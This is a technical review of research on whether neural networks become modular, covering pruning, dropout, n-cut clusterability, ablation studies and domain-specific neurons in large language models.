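The number of training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of inputs. A network can learn that an output doesn't depend on a certain input only if its training examples include some that are close together in all their inputs. If "close" means within a fifth of each input's range, four inputs give 5⁴ = 625 regions and eight give 390,625, and each region needs several examples. A network that already had the right modules would avoid this growth because it could learn each function separately.

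Networks trained with the noise penalty also coped better with noise than networks trained with L2, once they had enough examples to become modular. The gains in generalisation came from a different experiment, in which the researchers built in the modules beforehand and used only ordinary weight decay. The network had to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs from examples in which both had the same sign. With a separate module for each input, it usually predicted the function just as well when the signs differed, while fully connected networks did much worse. But in about 2 or 3 of 20 runs, the modular network learned another function that fitted the training examples equally well. This experiment shows that built-in modules can improve generalisation, but not that the noise penalty does.

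### Groups that compete for inputs

Jacobs and Jordan (1990), in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, made several small networks compete to learn the training examples, so that each came to handle different examples. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, applied this idea within a single layer. They divided its 512 units into groups, usually four. For each image, they kept only the group with the strongest activity and set the others to zero.

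Two extra terms in the error affect how the groups compete. One rewards a clear winner for each image. The other rewards equal use of the groups across a batch of images. Without it, one group could win every image, learn from all of them and become even stronger. Neither term uses the image's label. In most experiments the boundaries between groups are soft, and training can widen one group while narrowing others.

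Rossigneux and Haroun justify the method by arguing that forcing modular wiring directly lowers accuracy and produces no meaningful specialisation. For comparison, they use a penalty from *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* that concentrates weights inside preset groups. The table shows accuracy on two photograph datasets with 100 categories each, then three measures of specialisation on the first dataset, ImageNet-100.

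| | Ordinary training | Forced modular wiring | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ImageNet-100 | 58.8% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 47.8% | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| Bits about the category given by the most active group | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| Extra harm to a group's own categories, second layer | 10.6 points | 21.9 points | 11.0 points |
| Extra harm to a group's own categories, third layer | 6.8 points | 13.9 points | 18.2 points |

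For the last two rows, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each category to the group that most often had the strongest response to it. They then disabled each group and compared the drop in accuracy on its own categories with the drop on all others.

The accuracy figures don't support the first half of the argument. Forced wiring and competition each lowered accuracy by about one point on ImageNet-100, and neither lowered it on CIFAR-100. The evidence on specialisation is mixed. Knowing which group is most active gives far more information about the category after competition (the maximum for four groups is 2 bits). But disabling a group in the network with forced wiring also harmed that group's own categories most, and in the second layer the difference between its own and other categories was twice as large as with competition. These results come from one network of each kind. The clearest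 weakness of forced wiring was imbalance. In the third layer, one group had 86 of the 100 categories, while competition gave each group between 23 and 28.

The groups also matched categories that people would recognise. Pairs from the same broad class, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as they would by chance. With more groups, the divisions became finer.

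Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a network with the same two terms but kept all the groups active during training. Its groups still responded to different categories, but accuracy fell when only the winner was active during testing. They call these groups co-adapted specialists because each had come to depend on the others. Switching off the losers during training prevents this, but it can also leave the groups with outputs that don't combine well. When competition applied to two layers, accuracy was 59.4% with one group active in each layer and 36.2% with all of them active.

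### Comparing the four pressures

| Pressure | What it requires | Reported cost | What became modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Positions for the units and repeated swaps | Up to 11 times the error on formulas, 0.5 points on digits | Wiring, and function in some tasks |
| Sparsity (L1) | A penalty strength; separate task outputs to measure the result | Unclear, because the accuracy comparison concerns sharing | Function, mostly in later layers |
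| Noise or its penalty | Suitable nonlinear units and examples that grow exponentially with the inputs | More error as the noise gets stronger | Wiring |
| Competition | A number of groups and roughly equal use of them | About 1 point on ImageNet-100, none on CIFAR-100 | Function |

These drawbacks were observed on different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but the methods' requirements differ more clearly. With distance, sparsity or noise, training determines the number of modules, so a network can stay connected where a task needs it. Competition fixes the number in advance and rewards equal use of the modules even if the natural parts of the task are unequal. But it was the only method tested on photographs of many kinds of objects, where nobody could specify the correct modules beforehand. The noise experiments relied on tasks that split exactly by input, and the amount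 of data they need would be a serious obstacle for photographs with thousands of pixels unless the relevant number of dimensions were much smaller.

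## How clusterable ordinary trained networks are

The networks in the previous section were trained with a penalty, noise or competition that could make them modular. People usually train networks only to perform a task, and it is less obvious how modular those networks are. In the standard measurement, from 2021, Filan and colleagues applied the n-cut to image classifiers, dividing each network into 12 groups and usually comparing it with 50 shuffled copies.

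### Small networks on digits and clothing

The simplest networks had four middle layers of 256 units and classified small grey images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Filan and colleagues trained five networks per condition for 20 passes through the data and measured their modularity. They then trained the networks for another 20 passes while removing the weakest weights, until 90% of all weights were gone. They included this pruning because pressure to save connections may have made organisms modular. Some networks were also trained with dropout, which switched off each unit with probability one half, or with an L1 or L2 penalty. The table gives average n-cuts for the digit networks, where lower means more modular.

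| Training | Before pruning | Shuffled copies | After pruning | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 10.02 | 10.17 | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| L1 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 10.06 | 2.72 |
| L2 | 9.64 | 9.39 | 8.34 | 8.60 |

Before training, the n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4, so training made nearly all the networks more clusterable in absolute terms. Only the pruned L1 networks stayed close to their starting values. Pruning lowered the n-cut further in the other three conditions, but the earlier experiment with random labels showed that it does this even when a network learns nothing. It is fairer to compare each network with its shuffled copies. Every network trained with dropout or with nothing added had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its copies, before and after pruning, on both digits and clothing.

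Dropout had the clearest effect. Among pruned digit networks, it lowered the n-cut by 0.53 and widened the gap with the shuffled copies from 0.30 to 0.90. The clothing networks showed the same pattern. This was surprising because dropout discourages units from relying on a few others, so one might expect it to spread connections more widely. A later section discusses possible reasons.

Shuffling the weights of an L1-regularized network made it far more clusterable, possibly because L1 disables whole units. Suppose 300 strong weights remain between two layers of 256 units. If training has concentrated them among 20 units in each layer, each of those units has 15 strong connections, and any way of dividing them into groups cuts many connections. Shuffling spreads the same weights over all 512 units, about one per unit, which makes it easy to find groups with few connections leaving them. If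 this explanation is right, the L1 networks have few active units rather than unusually tangled connections.

The differences between conditions are real but modest. On average, about 84% of a group's connection weight (the n-cut divided by 12) went to other groups in unpruned networks with nothing added, compared with 74% after pruning and 70% with both pruning and dropout. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), says that trained networks are "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

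The 2020 version also reports a negative result on CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs were reduced to small grey images. It used four groups, 320 shuffled copies per network and ten networks per condition. Without dropout, five of the ten pruned CIFAR-10 networks were *less* clusterable than all their shuffled copies, and only one was more clusterable than all of its copies. With dropout, nine of the ten were more clusterable than all their copies. Both kinds of network classified about 42% of new photographs correctly, so the more modular wiring made little difference to accuracy.

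### Learning matters, but the labels can be random

In networks that failed to learn random labels, the n-cut before pruning stayed at the level of untrained networks, even after 1,000 passes. This suggests that changing the weights many times by gradient descent is not enough to lower the n-cut.

Filan and colleagues then cut the set of random images from 60,000 to 3,000, few enough to memorise. Without dropout, all ten networks memorised the labels, and their n-cut after pruning averaged 8.75, compared with 9.15 for their shuffled copies. With dropout, the networks got only 21% of the labels right on average, and just six of the ten were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies. Clusterability therefore seems to come from learning rather than from training alone.

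But the networks that memorised random labels had slightly lower n-cuts than the ones that learned to read digits (8.75 compared with 8.88). Random labels have no subtasks for modules to match, so a low n-cut isn't evidence that a network has divided its task into natural parts.

The clustering comes both from which connections pruning leaves in place and from how the surviving weights are arranged. In the stricter test, which shuffles only the surviving weights, the shuffled copies had lower n-cuts than ordinary shuffles, so pruning had removed connections in a pattern that favours modules. The trained networks had lower n-cuts still, so the placement of their strong and weak weights also favoured modules.

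### Larger image networks

The results were less consistent in convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. In small networks with three layers of 64 filters, pruning lowered the n-cut in most conditions but left the networks less clusterable than their shuffled copies. With nothing added, pruned digit networks averaged 10.46 and their copies 10.03. L2 had the opposite effect to the one it had in fully connected networks. Before pruning, it lowered the n-cut to 8.05, far below the shuffled copies' 10.25, but after pruning the n-cut was 10.75, no longer below that of the shuffled copies.

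A larger convolutional network with 13 filter layers, trained on CIFAR-10 in full colour, was more clusterable than its copies mainly when training included both dropout and pruning. With both, its n-cut was 6.34, compared with 7.98 for the copies. With pruning alone, its n-cut was 8.13, compared with 3.60 for the copies.

Filan and colleagues also measured six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared each with 100 shuffled copies.

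| Network | n-cut | Average of shuffled copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 1.1% |

All six networks had lower n-cuts than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies, though for some the difference was very small. ResNet-50's n-cut was only 1.4% below the average of its copies, but this amounted to 60 standard deviations because the copies barely varied. Inception-V3 had by far the lowest n-cut, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture. Its engineers split many of its stages into parallel branches, and shuffling weights within a layer leaves those branches in place. Its copies therefore had n-cuts almost as low, which means that training contributed very little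 to Inception-V3's low n-cut.

### Tasks with separable parts

If modules come from computing different things independently, a task that requires this should produce more of them. Filan and colleagues built such a task by squeezing two digits side by side into one image. In the "different" version, the digits were random and the label was the last digit of their sum, so a 7 next to an 8 had the label 5. A network could read each half separately and then combine the results. In the "same" version, both halves showed the same digit and the label was that digit, so processing the halves separately was less useful. They also made both versions with images of clothing, using category numbers in place of the digits.

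| Pruned networks | n-cut | Shuffled copies | More clusterable than all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, same | 8.92 | 9.04 | 3 of 5 |
| Digits, different | 8.46 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Clothing, same | 8.45 | 8.80 | 4 of 5 |
| Clothing, different | 8.64 | 9.05 | 5 of 5 |

The digit networks behaved as predicted. The clothing networks had a higher n-cut on the task that should have made them more modular, although it was slightly further below the n-cut of their shuffled copies. Differences in task difficulty may complicate the comparison, since the clothing networks got about 94% of new images right on the "same" task and 72% on the "different" one.

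Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in an image, so placing two images side by side wouldn't separate their units. Filan and colleagues instead stacked the two images as separate colour channels. Networks trained to add the stacked images were somewhat more clusterable than those trained on matching images, but after pruning, none was more clusterable than all its copies.

There is direct evidence that the digit networks separated the two halves of the image, at least in their first layer. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) grouped the units of fully connected networks trained on the sum task and mapped which pixels each group's activity tracked. Almost every group tracked one half of the image, much more so than random groups of the same size.

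Another task had two inputs, *x* and *y*, and 512 outputs, each the sum of a different selection from nine terms such as *x*² and *x*²*y*². Many outputs share terms, so it makes sense to compute each term once and reuse it. With pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 8.01, well below the 9.30 of their copies. Adding L1 lowered the n-cut to 6.67, and all five networks were more clusterable than all their copies, unlike the L1 networks trained on images. This fits the earlier finding that L1 produces modules on arithmetic tasks with shared parts. But the error on new examples was eight times as high with L1.

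In another experiment, Filan and colleagues mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. The mixture gave an n-cut of 7.96, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone. This was unexpected, because the mixture should give a lower n-cut than either dataset alone if different regions of a network specialise in different kinds of input. When each kind of image had its own set of labels, which should make separation easier, the n-cut was 8.26.

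In the doctoral dissertation *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) describes the results across datasets as ambiguous and says that no simple theory predicts them. That seems fair, because separable tasks can encourage clustering, but networks also cluster without such tasks and sometimes don't cluster more when trained on them.

### What happens when a cluster is disabled

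A cluster in the weights matters for understanding a network only if its units do something together. The 2020 version first checked this in one clothing classifier by disabling each cluster's units one layer at a time. Many of these groups were too small to matter, and disabling others did little damage. Disabling a few lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and by more than disabling any of 100 random groups of the same size.

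It then disabled two important groups at once. If disabling an early group X has no effect once a later group Y is disabled, everything X computes may pass through Y. By this reasoning, several groups from the same cluster seemed to send information to one another, as one would expect of a module. The inference isn't certain, because disabling Y could also lower accuracy so much that disabling X has no further effect.

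Hod and colleagues ran a larger test on five kinds of image network. They looked for two properties that a specialised group of units should have: importance, meaning that the network does worse without the group, and coherence, meaning that its units respond to related features. They divided each network into 16 clusters, or 32 for ImageNet models, and compared the part of each cluster in a given layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer.

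For each cluster part, let *p* be its rank among the random groups, scaled so that a value near 0 means that almost none of them did as much damage. Hod and colleagues combined the ranks into the Fisher statistic:

−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ, summed over all *n* cluster parts

Clusters no better than random groups would score about 0.98. The logarithm gives great weight to the few most damaging parts. For example, an exceptionally important part at *p* = 0.025 and an exceptionally unimportant one at *p* = 0.975 together score about 1.86, well above 0.98.

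Hod and colleagues therefore also calculated an average effect. If disabling a cluster part does damage *x* and disabling one of the random groups does damage *μ* on average, the effect is 2*x*/(*x* + *μ*), which is 1 when *x* = *μ*. They applied the same formula to how unevenly the damage fell across image categories. The table shows the results for clusters based on weights across the whole network.

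| Network | Fisher statistic, damage | Average effect, damage | Average effect, unevenness across categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

All five networks had more highly damaging clusters than expected by chance, but in three of them the typical cluster did less damage than a random group. Clustering by weights can therefore identify groups worth studying, though most clusters in those three networks may not be.

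The last column is evidence against clusters specialising in particular categories. Disabling VGG-16's clusters did more damage than disabling random groups, but the damage was spread more evenly over the categories. Disabling a module for recognising dogs would have concentrated the damage on dog categories. The clusters could still specialise in features that many categories share, such as textures or shapes.

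To test for this, Hod and colleagues searched for an image that excited all of a group's units as strongly as possible. If one image can excite them all, the group's units probably detect related things. In the ImageNet VGG networks, clusters had an average effect of 1.04 to 1.10, which corresponds to roughly 10% to 20% more activity than random groups. In smaller networks, the effect for clusters based on weights was close to 1, apart from 0.87 in one case.

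The strongest results, 1.33 and 1.38, came from the CIFAR-10 network when Hod and colleagues grouped units by correlated activity instead of by weights. This grouping method partly guarantees the result, because units that respond to the same images are easier to excite together with one image.

Clusters might also consist of near-duplicate units, which would be coherent without forming an interesting module. Hod and colleagues argue against this by pointing to networks trained without dropout or L2, which should contain fewer duplicates but still gave positive results. This argument is hard to assess because their tables list identical figures for these networks under importance and coherence, so one set must be a copying error. They also point out that grouping by activity, which should find more duplicates, didn't reliably find more important groups. Filan concludes that the clusters play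 some functional role, but that it is unclear which.

### Making networks more clusterable

Filan and colleagues also tried to increase clusterability directly, by penalising eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian during training. A small second eigenvalue means that a network is easy to divide in two, and a small *k*th eigenvalue means that it is easy to divide into *k* groups. Eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce the penalty. The n-cut is awkward to use this way because finding the best groups involves discrete choices.

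Let *λ* be an eigenvalue and *f* its eigenvector, scaled so that the sum of *d*ᵢ*f*ᵢ² over all units is 1, where *d*ᵢ is a unit's degree. If the connection between units *i* and *j* becomes slightly stronger, *λ* changes at the rate

(*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ)² − *λ*(*f*ᵢ² + *f*ⱼ²)

In the graph of two triangles joined by a bridge, the second eigenvalue, *λ*, is 0.205. The rate at which *λ* changes with a connection's weight is 0.124 for the bridge, −0.041 for the connection between nodes 1 and 2, and −0.011 for each connection from those nodes to node 3. Gradient descent on *λ* would therefore weaken the bridge and strengthen both triangles, without anyone specifying the modules.

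Filan and colleagues penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues in small networks that classified digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. They trained ten networks in each condition.

| Eigenvalue penalty | Pruning | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

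Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, and networks trained without pruning lost none. But these networks were on average less clusterable than their shuffled copies, so the penalty had mainly changed the sizes of the weights rather than arranging them into modules. With pruning, seven of the ten networks were more clusterable than all their copies, but accuracy was 3.8 percentage points lower. The method also requires calculating eigenvalues repeatedly during training, and the dissertation reports that it fails on convolutional networks.

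A much simpler method worked better in fully connected networks. Before training the network as usual, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each unit in the middle layers one of ten tags, then multiplied the weights between units with the same tag by 4.6 and between units with different tags by 0.6. About one connection in ten joins units with the same tag, so the average size of the weights stays the same (0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1).

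After pruning, the digit networks had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their shuffled copies and 8.88 for networks with ordinary initialization. On average, slightly less than half of a group's connection weight was on connections leaving the group. Accuracy was 98.3%, compared with 98.4% for the ordinarily initialized networks. In convolutional networks, a milder version of the method had little effect.

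This result bears on why ordinary networks are tangled. Modular solutions exist that are nearly as accurate, and gradient descent stays near them if it starts there. But in the evolutionary experiments with a fixed goal, populations that started with modules often lost them. The comparison is loose, because the networks trained by gradient descent had only 40 passes and pruning may have helped to preserve their groups. The tags were random, so the groups had no connection with any part of the task at the start, and low n-cuts obtained this way don't show that each group has acquired its own function.

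### Transformers

All these measurements are on image classifiers from 2021 or earlier. No published study appears to have applied the n-cut to all the units of a large language model. One obstacle, Filan explains, is that language models are transformers, and it isn't obvious how to turn a transformer's attention layers into a graph with fixed connections. These layers let each position in a text draw on information from other positions, and how strongly two positions interact depends on the text. Single units may also be the wrong nodes, and combinations of units that stand for recognisable features might be better.

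*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) avoids the problem of attention by measuring only the blocks of fully connected layers in a transformer that processes images. The study treats each of the 12 blocks as a graph of 4,608 nodes, divides the nodes into 12 groups, and compares the graph with 20 shuffled copies. Pruning made the weights more modular, as it had in the small networks of 2021, but did not make the computation more modular.

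Even the change in the weights should be interpreted with care, because the n-cut counts every group equally, whatever its size. Groups with fewer than 1% of a block's nodes made up 20% of all groups in the unpruned model and about 40% in the pruned ones, but held at most 1.5% of the nodes in total. These tiny groups could therefore strongly affect the score without reflecting the structure of most of the network.

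*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) represents GPT-2, a language model, as a graph whose nodes are the model's 144 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention layers. The study links two heads when it selects at least one of three communication channels between them. The largest connected part of the graph has 133 heads and 717 links. The study's main division of this part has five groups and a *Q* of 0.283, and ten runs of the clustering algorithm gave values from 0.264 to 0.285.

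GPT-2's *Q* of 0.283 is not evidence of modules by itself, because it is about what chance would produce. A standard approximation for random graphs gives about 0.28 for a graph with 133 nodes and 717 equal links, and about 0.48 for the 200-node example discussed earlier. The comparison is rough because the links in GPT-2 have different strengths.

Which heads are grouped together is more informative. GPT-2 has five known induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. All five were in the same group in each of the ten runs. If heads were assigned at random to groups of these sizes, these five would share a group about one time in 440. That group also always included two of the three heads known for copying the right name into a sentence, but never the third.

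## Whether trained networks divide tasks among separate groups of units

Clusters in a network's wiring don't necessarily perform separate functions. When Hod and colleagues disabled clusters in image classifiers, some were important, but the damage wasn't concentrated on particular categories of image. Most research on how networks divide tasks therefore starts from the tasks instead of the wiring. Researchers identify the units that matter for each task, then check whether different tasks depend on different units.

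### Ablation and double dissociation

Ablation means disabling part of a network and measuring how much performance drops on each task. A single ablation can be misleading. Suppose all of a network's units serve both a hard task and an easy one. Disabling a random tenth of them might lower accuracy by 20 points on the hard task and 2 on the easy one, so those units would look specialised for the hard task. A double dissociation also requires a second part whose loss lowers accuracy on the easy task but not the hard one. The fragility of the hard task can't explain both results.

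Tests for double dissociation can miss groups of units that are able to do a task. If either of two groups can do the task alone, disabling just one doesn't reduce performance, so neither seems to be involved. Béna and Goodman point out that studies of single lesions can give a wrong or biased picture of causes even when they find a double dissociation.

The result also depends on what replaces the disabled units' activity. Zero is the simplest choice, but a unit whose activity normally stays around 5 may never reach zero. The rest of the network may then fail because the value is unusual rather than because the unit's signal is missing.

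### Early findings

Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, trained simple recurrent networks, whose units feed back into each other, on many tasks at once. They found groups of units that were each engaged in particular tasks. To find such groups, they compared how much a unit's activity varied across the trials of two tasks, A and B:

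(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

The result is 1 if the unit varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0.5 if its variance is three times as large in A. Clear groups appeared in networks that used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, but not in networks that used tanh. When Saha and colleagues repeated the comparison with two unrelated tasks, 74% of units in the softplus network had more than three times as much variance in one task as in the other, compared with 30% in the tanh network.

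*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs et al., 2022) reports a similar division in image networks trained to recognise both faces and objects. These networks separated into two subnetworks, one for each task, without being designed to.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are neural nets modular?*, looked for the weights that perform each function in a trained network. They kept the weights fixed and trained an on/off switch for each one, so that the weights left on could perform a chosen function. The networks used different weights for different operations, but they also tended to use different weights when the same operation recurred in a different place, where a programmer would write one routine and call it twice. Two copies of one routine can easily produce a double dissociation, so finding one is evidence that a network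 has separate parts, but not that those parts are reusable.

Searching for a subnetwork may also create one that the network wasn't using. Researchers have found on/off patterns that make even a random, untrained network perform well. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used the same kind of search and checked for this problem, finding that subnetworks in trained networks performed much better than those in random ones.

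They had a similar problem when they tried to identify a digit from a group's activity. A newly trained output layer could recognise the digit very well even if the group's internal connections were random, because the activity still contained so much of the original image. They therefore passed each group's output through just five units, which could represent which digit it was but little else about the image.

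### How separate the wiring has to be

The two groups of 25 units described at the start specialised only weakly when *Q* was 0.4, although each received its own digit and needed only one bit of information about the other group's digit. The 2021 study used groups of 100 units. Two of its three measures of specialisation began to rise only when *Q* was above 0.49, out of a maximum of 0.5. The third, based on the on/off switches, rose earlier, but only slightly until *Q* was about 0.4.

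A *Q* of 0.49 means that about 1% of the possible connections between the groups are present. That is 100 connections in each direction for groups of 100 units, which have 10,000 possible connections each way, but only about six for groups of 25 units, which have 625. *Q* is the same in both cases because it depends only on the share, although 100 connections can carry far more information than six. In the later study, Béna and Goodman varied group size and the number of connections separately. When each group received its own image, the number of connections was the main influence on specialisation.

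Group size mattered most when both groups received both images. The groups specialised when each was too small to recognise both digits by itself. Larger groups could each recognise both digits, so dividing the task had less benefit.

Specialisation also depended on the data. It fell when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one digit then revealed a lot about the other. It was stronger when one group received digits and the other received letters. Real data often has such correlations. For example, a picture of a horse is more likely than a picture of a car to have a green background. Specialisation also changed while a network was processing its input, depending on when information arrived and how much could pass between the groups.

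These are tiny networks with two groups fixed in advance, so the threshold of 0.49 probably doesn't apply elsewhere. The more general finding is that specialisation appeared when units or connections were scarce and the task had parts worth separating.

### Modules made of combinations of units

Disabling whole units can fail to reveal a division of labour between combinations of units, such as the sum and the difference of two activities. Saha and colleagues therefore looked for modules at three levels, each using a different kind of matrix to turn a network's activities into a new list of numbers. One block of that list is for task A, another is for task B, and the rest is for everything else.

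- At the unit level, the matrix only reorders the units, so each block is a set of whole units.
- At the orthogonal level, the matrix can rotate the activity, which allows combinations at right angles to each other, such as *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*.
- At the linear level, the matrix can also stretch and skew the activity, as long as the change can be undone and the stretching isn't too uneven.

The search rewards a matrix if a simple readout can produce task A's correct answers from the first block and task B's from the second. Saha and colleagues test the resulting matrix by running the original network on new trials. At every time step, they apply the matrix, set one block to zero, convert the values back to unit activities, and let the network continue.

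They score the outcome with a double dissociation index. The index is the smaller of the two intended losses of accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended losses, with negative results set to zero. The table gives average accuracies for networks that received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report whichever one a signal indicated.

| Disabled part | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
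|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 ≈ 0.28 on a scale that ends at 1. Guessing gives 50% on this task, so an ablation can lower performance by only about 37 points before it reaches chance. The separation is therefore much cleaner than the raw score suggests. It isn't complete, because disabling the remainder lowers performance on both tasks by about 15 points, so they also share something.

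Only a linear matrix separated motion from colour; reordering and rotation both gave scores near zero. Among the networks trained on eleven tasks, however, rotation was enough to separate two unrelated tasks in the tanh network (0.37, compared with 0.00 for units and 0.47 for a linear matrix). The softplus network, already at 0.59 with units, reached 0.73 with rotation and 0.70 with a linear matrix. These scores are close to the highest that could be expected, a little under 0.8, because a random response is right 20% of the time on these tasks.

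Saha and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary image and language models, looking for separate blocks for the content and style of pictures, and for the grammar and meaning of sentences. In one image model, they counted how many of each picture's 99 nearest neighbours shared its style. With reordered units, the style block gave only 1.1 times as many same-style neighbours as the content block. The ratio was 7.2 with rotation and 16.1 with a linear matrix. Most other image models showed the same trend, but style was hard to separate at any level in the ResNet family.

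The image and language results are weaker evidence of modules because they come from comparing similar pictures and sentences, not from ablation. A network can contain information in a place that has almost no effect on its answers, as the motion and colour networks show. Saha and colleagues found single directions in those networks' activity that accounted for about three-quarters of the variance in the strength of the motion and colour evidence, but erasing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a point.

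### Could the search create the modules it finds?

A search with enough freedom might find two separable blocks in any network, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls. Across the ten motion and colour networks, the learned matrices scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random matrices with the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for matrices trained on shuffled answers. In every network, the learned matrix scored higher than all of these controls.

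Saha and colleagues also tried two pairs of tasks that share computations. In one pair, the network judged which of two stimuli was stronger, with a delay between them in one task and no delay in the other. In the second pair, one task added a second set of stimuli for the network to ignore. Even with the best settings for each pair, the linear matrix scored at most 0.002 in the tanh network and 0.052 in the softplus network. The 0.47 for unrelated tasks is also the best of several settings, and during training they kept the version of each matrix that did best on a rough substitute for the final score. Both choices could inflate the result, but the pairs that share computations had the same advantages and still scored close to zero.

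When Saha and colleagues shuffled the labels, the method no longer separated content from style in the image model. They also tried to separate a picture's exact content from its category, and the method failed, as it should, because the content determines the category.

These controls make it unlikely that the search finds modules where none exist. It is less clear what a linear separation means. Suppose one function uses *a* + *b* and another uses *a* + 1.1*b*. Few people would call these separate modules, because they depend on almost the same combination of units, but a matrix can still separate them perfectly. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the functions receive 2 and 2.1. To make the first value 0 and keep the second at 2.1, the ablation has to change *a* to −21 and *b* to 21.

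Such an ablation tests the network in a state that would never occur in normal use. In a tanh network, activities stay roughly between −1 and 1. Saha and colleagues limit how unevenly a matrix can stretch the activity, but some of their matrices for image models still stretched one direction around 10,000 times as much as another. Rotation doesn't have this problem, because setting part of a rotated list to zero cannot increase the total size of the activity. The 0.37 from rotation is therefore better evidence of modules in the tanh network than the higher score of 0.47. The presence of modules is more doubtful in the motion and colour networks, which separated only at the linear level.

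### Language models and the kinds of reasoning

In the largest test so far, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues studied whole units in six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They assigned many of the tasks to domains based on general knowledge of each brain network, without brain recordings for the task itself.

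Every task consists of paired prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Han and colleagues looked at the neurons in the models' fully connected layers and estimated each one's contribution as

(activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative prompt) × slope

The slope is how much the model's preference for the original answer grows per unit of the neuron's activity. If a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the slope is 0.2, its contribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that detects plurals but doesn't affect the verb has a slope of zero, so it contributes nothing.

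For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains, which means that two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons in the first case and about 6% in the second. Random sets of this size would share only 0.1%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance would predict.

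They then replaced the activity of one task's top neurons with the values from the alternative prompt and tested the network on other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the selected neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
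|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Language is the most separate domain. Separation is least certain for social reasoning, because the difference in its ablation results was not statistically significant. All six models showed the general pattern. Han and colleagues also disabled larger sets of neurons in one model while it answered a question about rubber bands. The model made grammatical mistakes without its language neurons but still got the physics right. Disabling its physical reasoning neurons instead led to wrong conclusions in grammatical sentences.

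The large losses depend partly on the kind of ablation. Substituting values from the alternative prompt removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, Han and colleagues found that the loss within formal reasoning was 32.9 points with these values, 8.0 with each neuron's average activity and 6.2 with zero. For physical reasoning, the losses were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points. Losses in other domains were smaller still, so the separation between domains remains, but the models could do most of these tasks fairly well without the selected neurons.

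The separation also weakens as the sets grow. With the top 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. In the one model tested this way, disabling that many neurons lowered performance by 43 points within a domain and 17 points in others. Some weakening is expected, since larger sets overlap more by chance. But the results suggest that each domain has a small core of specialised neurons, and that many other neurons contribute less and serve several domains.

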